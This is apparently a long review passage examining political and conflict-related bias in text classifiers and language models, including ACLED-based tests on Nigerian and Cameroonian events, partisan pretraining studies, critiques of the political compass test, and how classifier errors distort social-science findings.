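Hu and colleagues sought broad coverage to reduce regional bias, and they included a collection of articles from more than 400 news organisations around the world. But US outlets supplied 14.3 GB of the roughly 20 GB in their main news collection. The category containing two African sources, AllAfrica and News24, and two other outlets contributed 0.8 GB in total. The training text therefore contains many examples of American journalists describing a war involving the United States, and far fewer of Cameroonian journalists describing a raid on a village. ConfliBERT 2.0's larger corpus would correct this imbalance only if enough of the added text came from underrepresented places.

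Hu and colleagues describe their expert documents as objective records from non-partisan observers, but almost half of that text comes from the US State Department, part of a government that has taken sides in many conflicts. They also note that one side may call a group "rebels" while another calls it "freedom fighters". If most of the training text uses one of those terms for a group, the model may learn to associate the group's name with that term.

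The labels used to test these classifiers can have the same gaps as the news reports. Many researchers use labels from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), whose staff code events from news reports, aid organisations and government sources. According to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), ACLED records too few events in countries where the media have less access. The same study describes a stronger language bias in GDELT, an automated database that relies heavily on English-language news and misses local-language reports of conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia.

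An extrinsic test can't detect events that are missing from its labels. In an invented example, soldiers attack 50 villages near a city and 50 in a remote province. Journalists report 45 of the attacks near the city and 20 of the remote ones. A perfect classifier finds all 65 reports, so its measured recall is 100% in both places and its recall gap is zero. But a researcher who counts the results will conclude that attacks were more than twice as common near the city. Improving the classifier would not help, because the other 35 attacks were never reported.

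Coverage can also affect how a reported event is labelled. If the only source for a killing in a remote area is an army statement that calls the dead militants, ACLED's staff may have little reason to record it as anything other than a battle.

### When a battle becomes an attack on civilians

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested six models on 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. Nigeria has fought Boko Haram since 2009, and Cameroon has fought separatists in its English-speaking regions since protests there in 2016 turned into armed conflict. Half the events in each sample involved state actors, such as soldiers and police, and half involved non-state actors, such as insurgents and local militias. The models had to classify each event as violence against civilians, a battle, an explosion, a protest, a riot or a strategic development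 (a category that includes arrests and curfews).

Two of the models were fine-tuned on 81,104 ACLED events to adapt them to African conflicts. AfroConfliBERT was built from ConfliBERT, and AfroConfliLLAMA from Llama 3.2, a general model. The other four were general models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, prompted with a written instruction.

Muki and Owolabi were most interested in confusion between battles and violence against civilians. They named the two possible errors after their political effect:

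- False illegitimation: labelling a battle as violence against civilians. The rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of real battles.
- False legitimation: labelling violence against civilians as a battle. The rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of real attacks on civilians.

They then subtract the false legitimation rate from the false illegitimation rate. For example, the Cameroon sample has 339 battles and 362 attacks on civilians. Mistral, one of the general models, labelled 16 of the battles as attacks on civilians (a false illegitimation rate of 4.72%) and 6 of the attacks as battles (a false legitimation rate of 1.66%). The difference is 3.06 percentage points, so Mistral mislabelled battles at a higher rate than attacks on civilians.

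This table gives both error rates as percentages:

| Model | Nigeria: false illegitimation | Nigeria: false legitimation | Cameroon: false illegitimation | Cameroon: false legitimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 11.25 | 0.00 | 18.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 6.11 | 0.00 | 10.32 | 0.00 |
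| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.73 | 1.10 | 4.72 | 1.66 |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 1.22 | 0.73 | 4.13 | 1.66 |

The adapted models rarely made either error, and neither made one error significantly more often than the other. Gemma mislabelled up to 18.29% of battles but never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle.

Gemma's false legitimation rate of zero is less impressive than it looks, because a model that labelled every event as violence against civilians would have the same rate. Muki and Owolabi list the 20 Nigerian events on which the models disagreed most, and Gemma chose violence against civilians for 19 of them, including a 24-hour curfew. Its false legitimation rate also rose above zero when the prompt included examples. With three examples, Gemma labelled 9 of Cameroon's 362 attacks on civilians as battles, while its false illegitimation rate fell to 6.49%. With five, the false illegitimation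 rate rose to 10.03%.

A model can be inaccurate even when the difference is close to zero. With five examples in the prompt, Llama's two rates in Cameroon were almost identical, at 3.54% and 3.59%, yet the model had mislabelled 25 events. The measure also covers only a small part of the errors. Gemma made 382 errors in Cameroon, and only 62 were battles labelled as attacks on civilians.

The word "legitimation" is also too strong for the evidence. Muki and Owolabi treat the boundary between the two categories as the boundary between lawful and unlawful force, but armies can commit crimes during a battle. They also describe the difference as a measure of a model's attitude to state or non-state actors, but the formula doesn't take into account who the actors were, so Gemma's 62 errors could have made soldiers, rebels or both look worse.

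### State forces and armed groups

Muki and Owolabi compared how the models classified events involving state and non-state actors. They state in their abstract that, in Nigeria, state actors were legitimised 36.5% more often in identical tactical contexts. In the abstract, this figure follows a statement about the two adapted models, but neither has a result that large. The closest result is from Llama, a general model, which labelled state actors' events as violence against civilians 36.4 percentage points less often than non-state actors' events.

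That figure is a parity gap, since it compares how often each group gets a label and ignores whether the label is right. It also compares all the state events in the sample with all the non-state ones. Muki and Owolabi did not match the events, so the contexts were not identical. (An appendix defines the measure using the battle label, which would reverse the meaning of a negative number. The results and the discussion both use violence against civilians.)

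AfroConfliBERT's parity gap in Nigeria was −30.7 points, but its error rates for the two groups were similar. For state actors, its recall was 4.0 points lower and its false-alarm rate (the share of other events it wrongly labelled as violence against civilians) was 0.6 points lower, but neither difference was significant.

How can such a large parity gap come from such similar error rates? As in medicine, one group may simply have a higher base rate. Because the two groups are the same size, it is possible to calculate how much of the parity gap comes from unequal errors:

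part due to unequal errors = p × recall gap + (1 − p) × false-alarm gap

Here p is the share of all events that ACLED labels as violence against civilians, which was 27.3% in Nigeria. For AfroConfliBERT, the result is 0.273 × (−4.0) + 0.727 × (−0.6) = −1.5 points. The other 29.2 points come from differences in base rates in ACLED's labels. The last two columns below, which are not in the paper, repeat this calculation for every model. All figures are in percentage points, and negative numbers mean lower rates for state actors.

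| Model, Nigeria | Parity gap | Recall gap | False-alarm gap | Due to unequal errors | Due to base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −29.2 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −29.3 |
| Gemma | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 | −19.8 |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7 | −12.9 | −23.5 |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −22.5 | −5.3 | −10.0 | −22.3 |
| OLMo | −32.7 | −12.5 | −7.3 | −8.7 | −24.0 |

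AfroConfliBERT and Mistral have nearly the same parity gap, but for very different reasons. AfroConfliBERT mostly reproduced ACLED's labels. Mistral missed far more of the attacks that ACLED attributes to state actors, which is the error most likely to hide abuses by an army. Llama found attacks by both groups equally well, but it was much more likely to mislabel events as violence against civilians when they involved non-state actors. Gemma has the smallest parity gap and the lowest accuracy because it labelled so many events as violence against civilians, regardless of who was involved.

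AfroConfliLLAMA's recall gap of 6.6 points is statistically significant, so the adapted models do make some unequal errors, but the gap is small in absolute terms. The calculation implies that ACLED labels about 12% of the state events and 43% of the non-state events as violence against civilians. The sample therefore has about 60 such attacks by state actors, and 6.6 points is about four of them.

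In Cameroon, the parity gap is misleading in a different way, because false accusations against state actors made AfroConfliBERT look fairer. Its false-alarm rate was 8.4 points higher for state actors, a significant difference, and these false accusations offset about half of the gap in the labels. Its parity gap was therefore −5.8 points, compared with −11.6 for AfroConfliLLAMA. Without the false accusations, the two models would have had almost the same parity gap.

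### Is the difference in the labels real?

Some of the 30-point difference in Nigeria probably reflects what the groups do. Insurgents and kidnapping gangs often attack civilians, while soldiers and police also fight battles, make arrests and enforce curfews. Equal rates would therefore be the wrong target, as they are for many diagnoses.

The coding rules may also contribute to bias. In Muki and Owolabi's examples, when soldiers arrest civilians suspected of links with insurgents, the event is coded as a "strategic development", but when separatists kidnap a truck driver, it is coded as violence against civilians. The distinction is reasonable if the arrest is lawful, but it makes the state look less violent than it is if soldiers seize people arbitrarily.

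Unequal reporting could explain the rest. Witnesses may be afraid to accuse soldiers, and an army can publish its own version of events. This test can't separate unequal reporting from a real difference in behaviour, because ACLED provides its only record of what happened. Comparing ACLED's records with evidence from another source, such as human rights investigators' interviews with survivors, would help.

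A counterfactual test can also isolate the effect of the actor by changing "soldiers" to "militants" in the same report. Muki and Owolabi describe such swaps, for example from "police" to "unidentified armed group". However, the replacement terms in their results for Nigeria, such as "security forces", "government troops" and "authorities", all refer to the state's side. Changing "the military" to "security forces" doesn't show whether a model treats soldiers and rebels differently.

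### Adding "unprovoked" to a report

Muki and Owolabi also tested whether loaded wording changed the models' labels. They added phrases that condemned the attacker ("unprovoked", "using excessive force"), defended the attacker ("in self-defense") or named a source ("according to state media"). In other versions they replaced verbs, added words like "brutally" or removed place names. They also made neutral changes, such as replacing Monday with Tuesday, to measure the noise floor.

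The largest effect was in Cameroon, where "violating human rights" changed the label in four of six cases (66.7%), pooled across all the models, including the adapted ones. The confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. Phrases tested more often had smaller effects. In Nigeria, "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of labels and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral changes. Each figure comes from 114 runs, so the evidence for an effect is much stronger, although the runs reuse the same events.

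The next table shows the percentage of labels that changed after a neutral edit and after a phrase that condemned the attacker:

| Model | Nigeria: neutral | Nigeria: condemning | Cameroon: neutral | Cameroon: condemning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 5.3 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Gemma | 5.3 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama | 10.5 | 23.7 | 26.7 | 17.5 |
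| Mistral | 0.0 | 26.3 | 13.3 | 32.5 |
| OLMo | 5.3 | 34.2 | 13.3 | 37.5 |

AfroConfliBERT was very stable. It changed no labels in Cameroon after any kind of edit, and at most 7.9% in Nigeria. AfroConfliLLAMA was less stable. It changed 14.3% of its labels in Cameroon when the researchers replaced verbs, though that is barely above its noise floor. In Cameroon, Llama changed its answer more often after a neutral edit than after a condemnation, which suggests general instability more than sensitivity to moral language.

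The evidence for individual models is weak. Each neutral rate comes from only 15 or 19 runs. Only two of the 96 comparisons between a type of edit and the neutral changes were significant: condemning phrases for Mistral and for OLMo, both in Nigeria.

The changed labels may also not all have been mistakes. If a report says that soldiers killed two men while "violating human rights", that is some evidence that the men were civilians or prisoners. Replacing "killed" with "executed" likewise implies that the victim was not fighting back, so a careful human coder might change the label too. "Unprovoked" and "brutally" are better tests, because a battle can also be unprovoked and brutal. The flip rate doesn't include the direction of the change, so we can't tell from it whether a condemning phrase made a model more likely to record an attack on civilians.

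The general models' explanations did not reliably show what had caused their labels. When Llama changed a label, its explanation changed in 97.7% of cases but mentioned the added or altered words in only 18.2%. An analyst checking the explanations for the influence of loaded language would usually have missed it.

### Why a test of race or gender stereotypes would miss these errors

In Nigeria, the soldiers and the insurgents are mostly Nigerian men. A test that compares races, nationalities or sexes can't distinguish them, so it would not detect that Mistral missed a larger share of the soldiers' attacks than of the insurgents'. A model could associate Nigerians and Americans with violence equally strongly and still have this recall gap.

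Even if StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs included soldiers and rebels, they would show which traits a model associates with soldiers, not whether it classifies a killing by soldiers as a battle. That depends on how the model applies ACLED's categories to a particular report. Because these tests are built from pairs of social groups, they also have no items that could reveal some errors unrelated to a group. Gemma overused one label for many kinds of events, and OLMo changed its labels when someone added a phrase like "unprovoked".

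Religion is a partial exception. A stereotype test might show that a model associates Muslims with terrorism, which could affect how it labels reports about Boko Haram. A researcher would still need labelled reports to find out whether this association changes the labels.

### Fine-tuned and tested on ACLED

AfroConfliBERT labelled 97.2% of the Nigerian events and 94.3% of the Cameroonian ones correctly, while none of the general models reached 80% in either country. But both the adapted models' training labels and the test labels came from ACLED. Muki and Owolabi do not say whether they excluded the 2,000 test events from the 81,104 used for fine-tuning. If some events were in both sets, the adapted models could have memorised the answers, which would make their accuracy, balance and stability look better than they are.

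Even with no overlap, the test would be easier than real monitoring, because the models classified ACLED's own short descriptions of events rather than original news articles. The wording of a description may reveal the category that staff chose; "clashed with", for example, suggests a battle. A model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of these descriptions can learn ACLED's house style. Muki and Owolabi examined which parts of 20 descriptions most influenced AfroConfliBERT. The most influential part was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 60% of the descriptions and a punctuation mark in 40%. The researchers suspect that some of the model's stability comes from memorised formatting patterns, which would help little with newspaper articles.

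The comparison with general models was also uneven. Muki and Owolabi chose small models because they are cheap and fast to run, so the results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would perform. They recommend human review of about 47% of cases in Cameroon to keep accuracy above 80%, but that figure comes from Mistral. Both adapted models' accuracy in Cameroon was already well above 80% without review.

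The study also does not show that ConfliBERT's specialised pretraining made AfroConfliBERT more balanced. AfroConfliLLAMA, which was fine-tuned but had no such pretraining, was about as accurate and balanced. The labelled examples therefore probably account for most of both models' accuracy and balance. Fine-tuning plain BERT on the same events would test this directly.

Finally, a model that agrees with ACLED will repeat any mistakes in it. In one event from Nigeria, gunmen killed a police orderly and abducted a judge and a driver. ACLED records this as a battle, and the full report may justify that label, but five of the six models, including both adapted ones, chose violence against civilians. The test counted those five answers as errors and only Llama's, which agreed with ACLED, as correct.

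## Models trained on partisan news and forums

It is hard to trace a finished model's bias back to particular training text, so Feng and colleagues chose the text themselves. They trained copies of the same general models on text with a known political slant, then measured changes in the models' answers to a political questionnaire and in their errors on practical tasks.

### Scoring a model on the political compass

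The questionnaire is the political compass test, a popular online quiz. It has 62 statements, such as "the rich are too highly taxed", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (liberal to conservative).

For masked models, the software takes the ten most probable words for the gap in "I ... with this statement". It adds up the probabilities of words like "agree" and, separately, of words like "disagree", then records the answer with the higher total. A lead of more than 0.3 counts as strong. For example, totals of 0.55 for "agree" and 0.15 for "disagree" would be recorded as "strongly agree".

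Generative models write a reply to each statement, and a second model, called a stance detector, judges whether the reply agrees with it. Feng and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds, dropped replies where the detector's confidence was below 0.9, and averaged the rest. They checked 110 replies by hand and found that 30 took no clear position. The detector correctly judged 97% of the other 80.

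The masked version does not correct for a model's general preference for "agree". The log-probability score in *Hurtful Words* would do so by dividing by a prior. A model that filled the gap with "agree" after every statement would still get a position on the compass, even though its answers would have nothing to do with politics.

### How far partisan text moved the scores

Feng and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts in the same three categories. The "centrist" Reddit posts came from communities that were not about politics. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful. They wanted to find out whether text without open hatred could still make models biased on practical tasks.

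Left-leaning text generally moved the scores left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The exception was RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 for news. (These can't be simple averages of the sizes of the shifts, because that one shift of six points would bring the average for three Reddit collections to at least 2.0. Shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out.)

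The models mostly ended up further from the centre when trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 than when trained on earlier text. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

### Hate speech against different groups

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned plain RoBERTa and the four versions trained on left-leaning or right-leaning text to detect hate speech. On one of the two datasets, all five models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts) between 88.3% and 88.8%.

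The results by target group differed more. Each figure below is the average for the news and Reddit versions, calculated from the published results. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were hateful.

| Target of the hate speech | Accuracy: left / right | Precision: left / right | Recall: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 / 88.4 | 81.6 / 77.8 | 85.8 / 86.3 |
| Muslims | 89.9 / 89.0 | 81.4 / 78.1 | 85.8 / 87.4 |
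| LGBTQ+ people | 90.1 / 88.7 | 82.2 / 78.6 | 84.0 / 83.9 |
| Women | 87.1 / 86.2 | 79.3 / 75.7 | 76.5 / 78.8 |
| Christians | 87.7 / 88.6 | 81.9 / 80.4 | 74.1 / 80.6 |
| Men | 85.9 / 85.3 | 78.7 / 76.1 | 72.4 / 74.1 |
| White people | 85.7 / 86.6 | 78.2 / 81.5 | 74.1 / 72.8 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-trained models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-trained models at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. The accuracy figures mostly support this, but not for men. The model trained on right-leaning news did best on hate speech against men (86.9%), while the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts did worst (83.7%).

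The right-trained models were less accurate on hate speech against Black people, LGBTQ+ people and Muslims because they raised more false alarms, which lowered their precision. They found about as much of the hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people as the left-trained models did, and slightly more of that against Muslims. A forum that used a right-trained model would therefore delete more harmless posts, but it would not expose Black users to more abuse. Recall did differ for hate speech against Christians, of which the left-trained models missed about 26% and the right-trained models about 19%.

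The largest gaps in the table have little to do with partisan training, since both kinds of model missed about 14% of hate speech against Black people and more than a quarter of hate speech against white people. Feng and colleagues did not publish plain RoBERTa's results by group or fine-tune the centrist versions for these tasks, so it is unclear from their results whether left-leaning text helped or right-leaning text hurt.

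An overall score hides differences between groups because gains for one group offset losses for another and small groups barely affect the score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test posts are about group A and 100 are about group B. A detector that classifies 90% of posts correctly for both groups has the same overall accuracy as one that classifies 91% correctly for group A and 81% for group B.

### Misinformation from different sources

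Partisan training had a larger effect on how well the models detected misinformation overall. Plain RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, the left-trained versions 88.6% and 87.8%, and the right-trained versions 86.5% and 86.0%.

According to Feng and colleagues, left-trained models were stricter with right-leaning sources and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and right-trained models did the opposite. The table gives accuracy for some of the ten sources they list. The numbers of items and the two totals are not in the paper, but come from finding the smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

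| Source | Items | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 185 | 87.6 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| New York Times | 158 | 86.1 | 83.5 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Fox News | 87 | 93.1 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 92.0 |
| Breitbart | 46 | 91.3 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 84.8 |
| All five left-leaning sources | 607 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| All five right-leaning sources | 222 | 91.4 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 90.5 |

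The totals fit the claimed pattern only weakly. On average, the right-trained models classified about 10 more of the 607 left-leaning items correctly, and the left-trained models classified about 3 more of the 222 right-leaning items correctly. The pattern is clearest for CNN. For Fox and Breitbart, the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts did better than the one trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues describe.

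### Combining models of different leanings

If partisan models make different mistakes, combining them might cancel some of those mistakes out. Feng and colleagues tested a combination that had a balanced accuracy of 90.2% on the first hate speech dataset, compared with 88.8% for the best single partisan model. On misinformation it scored 90.9%, compared with 88.6%.

This does not show that political diversity caused the improvement. Combining several versions of a model often helps even when they differ only in their random starting points, so a fair comparison would need a combination of four models trained on the same text. Feng and colleagues also report only overall scores for the combination, which don't show whether it narrowed the gaps between groups.

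The study also does not show that a model's position on the political compass predicts its errors. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved the model six points on the social scale, while training on news generally moved the social score much less. Yet the models trained on left-leaning Reddit posts and left-leaning news were almost equally accurate at identifying hate speech against Black people (89.8% and 89.9%), Muslims (both at least 89.9%) and LGBTQ+ people (90.0% and 90.2%).

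### Answers that change with the wording

The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, which is a problem for chat models that tend not to take sides. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten chat models the test's statements and four options without requiring a choice. The model that picked an option most often did so only 75.8% of the time, and neither version of GPT-4 ever did. Of 100 sampled answers that picked no option, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals.

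Most earlier studies had ordered the model to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues found that the effect depended on the order's wording. Adding "or I will lose my job" made one version of GPT-3.5 comply more often but made the Llama 2 models stop complying.

Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. These two positions are further apart than those the compass website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

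Röttger and colleagues then asked the models for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear position. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. A change of political views would probably have produced some switches in both directions, so the format seems to have changed how readily the models agreed with statements in general.

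These criticisms apply only partly to Feng and colleagues, who let generative models answer freely and compared versions of the same model using the same prompts. They also tried several rewordings and describe the results as moderately stable. But rewording the question moved GPT-3.5 by 1.7 points on one scale and 2.5 on the other, more than the average effect of partisan text on RoBERTa. Comparing different models is rough, but the result gives more reason to trust the six-point shift than the small ones.

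*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire as a consistent basis for large comparisons and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because both models they tested with varied wording stayed on the liberal left throughout. The direction of a lean therefore seems more reliable than its size.

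### A measure based on an established survey

Even a stable score would be of limited use if the questions were poor. Feng and colleagues acknowledge complaints that the compass has unclear scoring, vague statements and a libertarian bias, and that it focuses on Western debates. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, add that its developers have published little about how they wrote or tested the statements, some of which are loaded or irrelevant, such as one about astrology.

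Their alternative uses questions on political attitudes from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They wrote three versions of each statement: the original, a rewording, and one that expresses the opposite political view. They combined each version with ten ways of asking for a response and ran each combination three times on 11 general models. For comparison, they did the same with the compass statements.

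For each side of politics, the score is the share of answers that agree with that side's statements minus the share that disagree. The overall score is then:

bias = (score for right-wing statements − score for left-wing statements) / 2

The bias score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a score of 0.4. It agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, for a score of −0.2. Its bias is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3, a moderate lean to the left. A model that agreed with everything would score 1 for both sides and have a bias of zero, so this measure corrects for the general tendency to agree.

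Faulborn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions leaned left, while their base models were close to zero on average. GPT-4 was near the centre. The compass exaggerated the bias of some models, especially GPT-3.5, but the two questionnaires ranked the models fairly similarly (rank correlations of 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones).

Even with the new questions, one base version of Llama 2 leaned left or right depending on how the prompt asked for a response. Faulborn and colleagues also found that the stance detector Feng and colleagues had used performed poorly on their own data, so they fine-tuned a replacement. It agreed well with human judgements after they discarded the third of the answers with the lowest confidence scores.

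### Predicting how a politician would answer

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, tried to stabilise the answers by giving the model more context. They used a questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had completed as candidates. The model sees one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 questions and predicts their answer to another. The bias is the average probability the model gives to "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes.

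Haller and colleagues report that this made the results more stable when they reworded the target question. Larger models also did better. The average size of the bias across seven questions was 28.7 percentage points for the smallest instruction-trained Llama 3.1 model, 9.4 for the middle one and 5.0 for the largest.

They also found that instruction training could reverse a bias. One statement was that it is best for a child if one parent stays at home. The middle-sized base model overestimated politicians' support for this view by 21 points, while the instruction-trained version underestimated it by 26.5. About 30% of the politicians agreed, so the average probability of "yes" was about 51% before instruction training and 3% afterwards. The apparent reversal could therefore be a change from near-even guesses to a confident "no", the majority answer, for almost everyone.

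In this test, a model has zero bias if it matches the Swiss parliament, so a score of zero does not mean the model is neutral. The test also measures how well a model predicts other people's opinions, and a model that does this accurately could still write slanted text. The test would be hard to use on the masked models in this field because 60 questions and answers are too long for RoBERTa to process at once.

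### Other models built for political text

Developers of other political models have mostly focused on accuracy. Kawintiranon and Singh (2022) trained PoliBERTweet, a masked language model, on 83 million tweets about the 2020 US presidential election and did not test it for bias. Some of the hashtags they used to collect tweets were one-sided. For example, "#dumptrump" matched 158,569 tweets and "#lovetrump" only 1,093. This imbalance may have had little effect, because the candidates' names alone accounted for the vast majority of matches.

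Kawintiranon and Singh came closest to testing for bias when they reported accuracy separately for each candidate. Their models had to decide whether a tweet supported, opposed or was neutral towards Trump or Biden. Every model they tested did better on tweets about Trump, which they attribute to the larger number of such tweets in the training text. They did not report whether the models more often missed support or opposition, although this would matter more to someone measuring a candidate's popularity.

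Balancing the training text is one possible safeguard. In *POLITICS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected the news articles that Feng and colleagues later used. They removed some so that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets each supplied about 780,000 articles. Left-leaning outlets still supplied about 38% of the words, right-leaning outlets 33% and centrist ones 29%, calculated by multiplying each outlet's number of articles by their average length.

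Liu and colleagues continued RoBERTa's training so that articles about the same event would have similar embeddings if they came from the same side of politics and different ones if they came from opposite sides. The model is therefore meant to associate wording strongly with ideology, and balanced text would not remove that association, nor is it meant to. An intrinsic test that counted the association as bias would be treating the model's intended behaviour as a fault. A user needs to know whether the model makes more mistakes about one side than the other.

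Dore, Cabrio and Villata (2025) trained RooseBERT on parliamentary speeches and political debates from several countries. The model was still in use in September 2026, when *Who Argues What?* applied it to political debates. Its best version correctly labelled the sentiment of 70.2% of British parliamentary speeches as positive or negative, compared with 62.3% for BERT. The main evaluation gives one score per task, with no breakdown by party, so readers can't tell from it whether the mislabelled speeches came mostly from one party.

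One of Dore and colleagues' experiments addresses uneven coverage. They trained a version of their model without debates from the House of Commons but kept speeches from Scotland, Ireland and Australia, and its accuracy on British speeches fell only to 69.5%. Leaving out a country's main parliament may therefore do little harm if the model has learned from similar ones. The result is weaker evidence about countries whose politicians debate in a very different style.

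A model built for political text can perform poorly when outsiders test it on ideology. *Political DEBATE* was built to classify political documents without task-specific training, and *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) lists it with POLITICS as one of two models suited to a wide range of political tasks. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) tested whether it could label sentences as economically left-wing, neutral or right-wing. Measured against experts' labels, its F1 score was 0.57 for neutral sentences, 0.12 for right-wing ones and almost zero for left-wing ones. A researcher who used the model's labels to compare parties could easily mistake its errors for a difference between the parties' texts.

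## When a biased text classifier distorts a research finding

In social science, a classifier's labels often become data. For example, a political scientist might label thousands of speeches as hostile or not, then test whether one party is more hostile than another. Although nobody acts on any single label, even occasional mistakes can distort the finding if they are more common for one group than another. They can create a false difference, as in the earlier example of attacks in two regions, or hide a real one.

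### An eight-point gap that does not exist

Suppose two parties each gave 1,000 speeches, and 20% of each party's speeches were hostile. A classifier finds 80% of each party's hostile speeches. It also wrongly flags 5% of party A's non-hostile speeches and 15% of party B's, perhaps because party B talks more about violent crime.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile speeches flagged | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
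| Other speeches flagged | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| All speeches flagged | 200 (20%) | 280 (28%) |
| Speeches labelled correctly | 920 (92%) | 840 (84%) |

The researcher would report that party B is eight points more hostile. The classifier's average accuracy is 88% and its recall gap is zero, so neither figure reveals the error. An ordinary significance test gives a P value below 0.0001 because it accounts for chance but not for the classifier's errors. Collecting more speeches would make the false result look more certain.

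The same errors can hide a real difference. If 30% of party A's speeches were hostile, the classifier would flag 27.5% of all the party's speeches, almost the same as the 28% it flags for party B.

Errors unrelated to party distort the comparison less. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of each party's other speeches, the measured rate would be 24% for both. A real gap between the parties would shrink, because the measured gap equals the real gap multiplied by the difference between the recall and the false-alarm rate. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a ten-point gap would be measured as seven points.

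In a logistic regression, or one with several explanatory variables, classification errors can exaggerate an effect even when they are unrelated to the other variables. Many researchers assume that such errors can only make an effect look smaller, but TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that this is true only in simple cases.

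A real example is Perspective, a classifier that a subsidiary of Google's parent company built to detect toxic comments. It agreed with human labels on 92% of comments from news sites, but it disproportionately flagged harmless comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but this relationship disappeared when human labels were used instead.

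TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers. Although 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

### A rating that depends on the politician

Bias of this kind can enter a model during fine-tuning. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) audited their own model in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*. They had fine-tuned a general Polish version of RoBERTa on political posts from social media to rate how positive a text was from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.87 with those of the human annotators, who were psychology students.

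The researchers then gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, with no other text. A name alone is neither positive nor negative, but the ratings ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. Politicians from the ruling coalition, United Right, tended to score lowest. The table shows how many points higher the opposition groups scored, after accounting for gender. It also shows the results for a second model, which the researchers trained without the 459 posts that mentioned these politicians.

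| Opposition group | Names alone: original | Names alone: posts removed | In political sentences: original | In political sentences: posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| New Left | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

A researcher who used the original model to compare posts about the government and the opposition could find a difference in tone even if the posts differed only in the names.

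Removing fewer than 6% of the training posts made every gap smaller, and the overall pattern was no longer significant at the 5% level. But the regressions cover only 22 politicians, so the individual figures are imprecise. Plisiecki and colleagues don't recommend removing names as a remedy, because political bias can also attach to other words and to abstract ideas.

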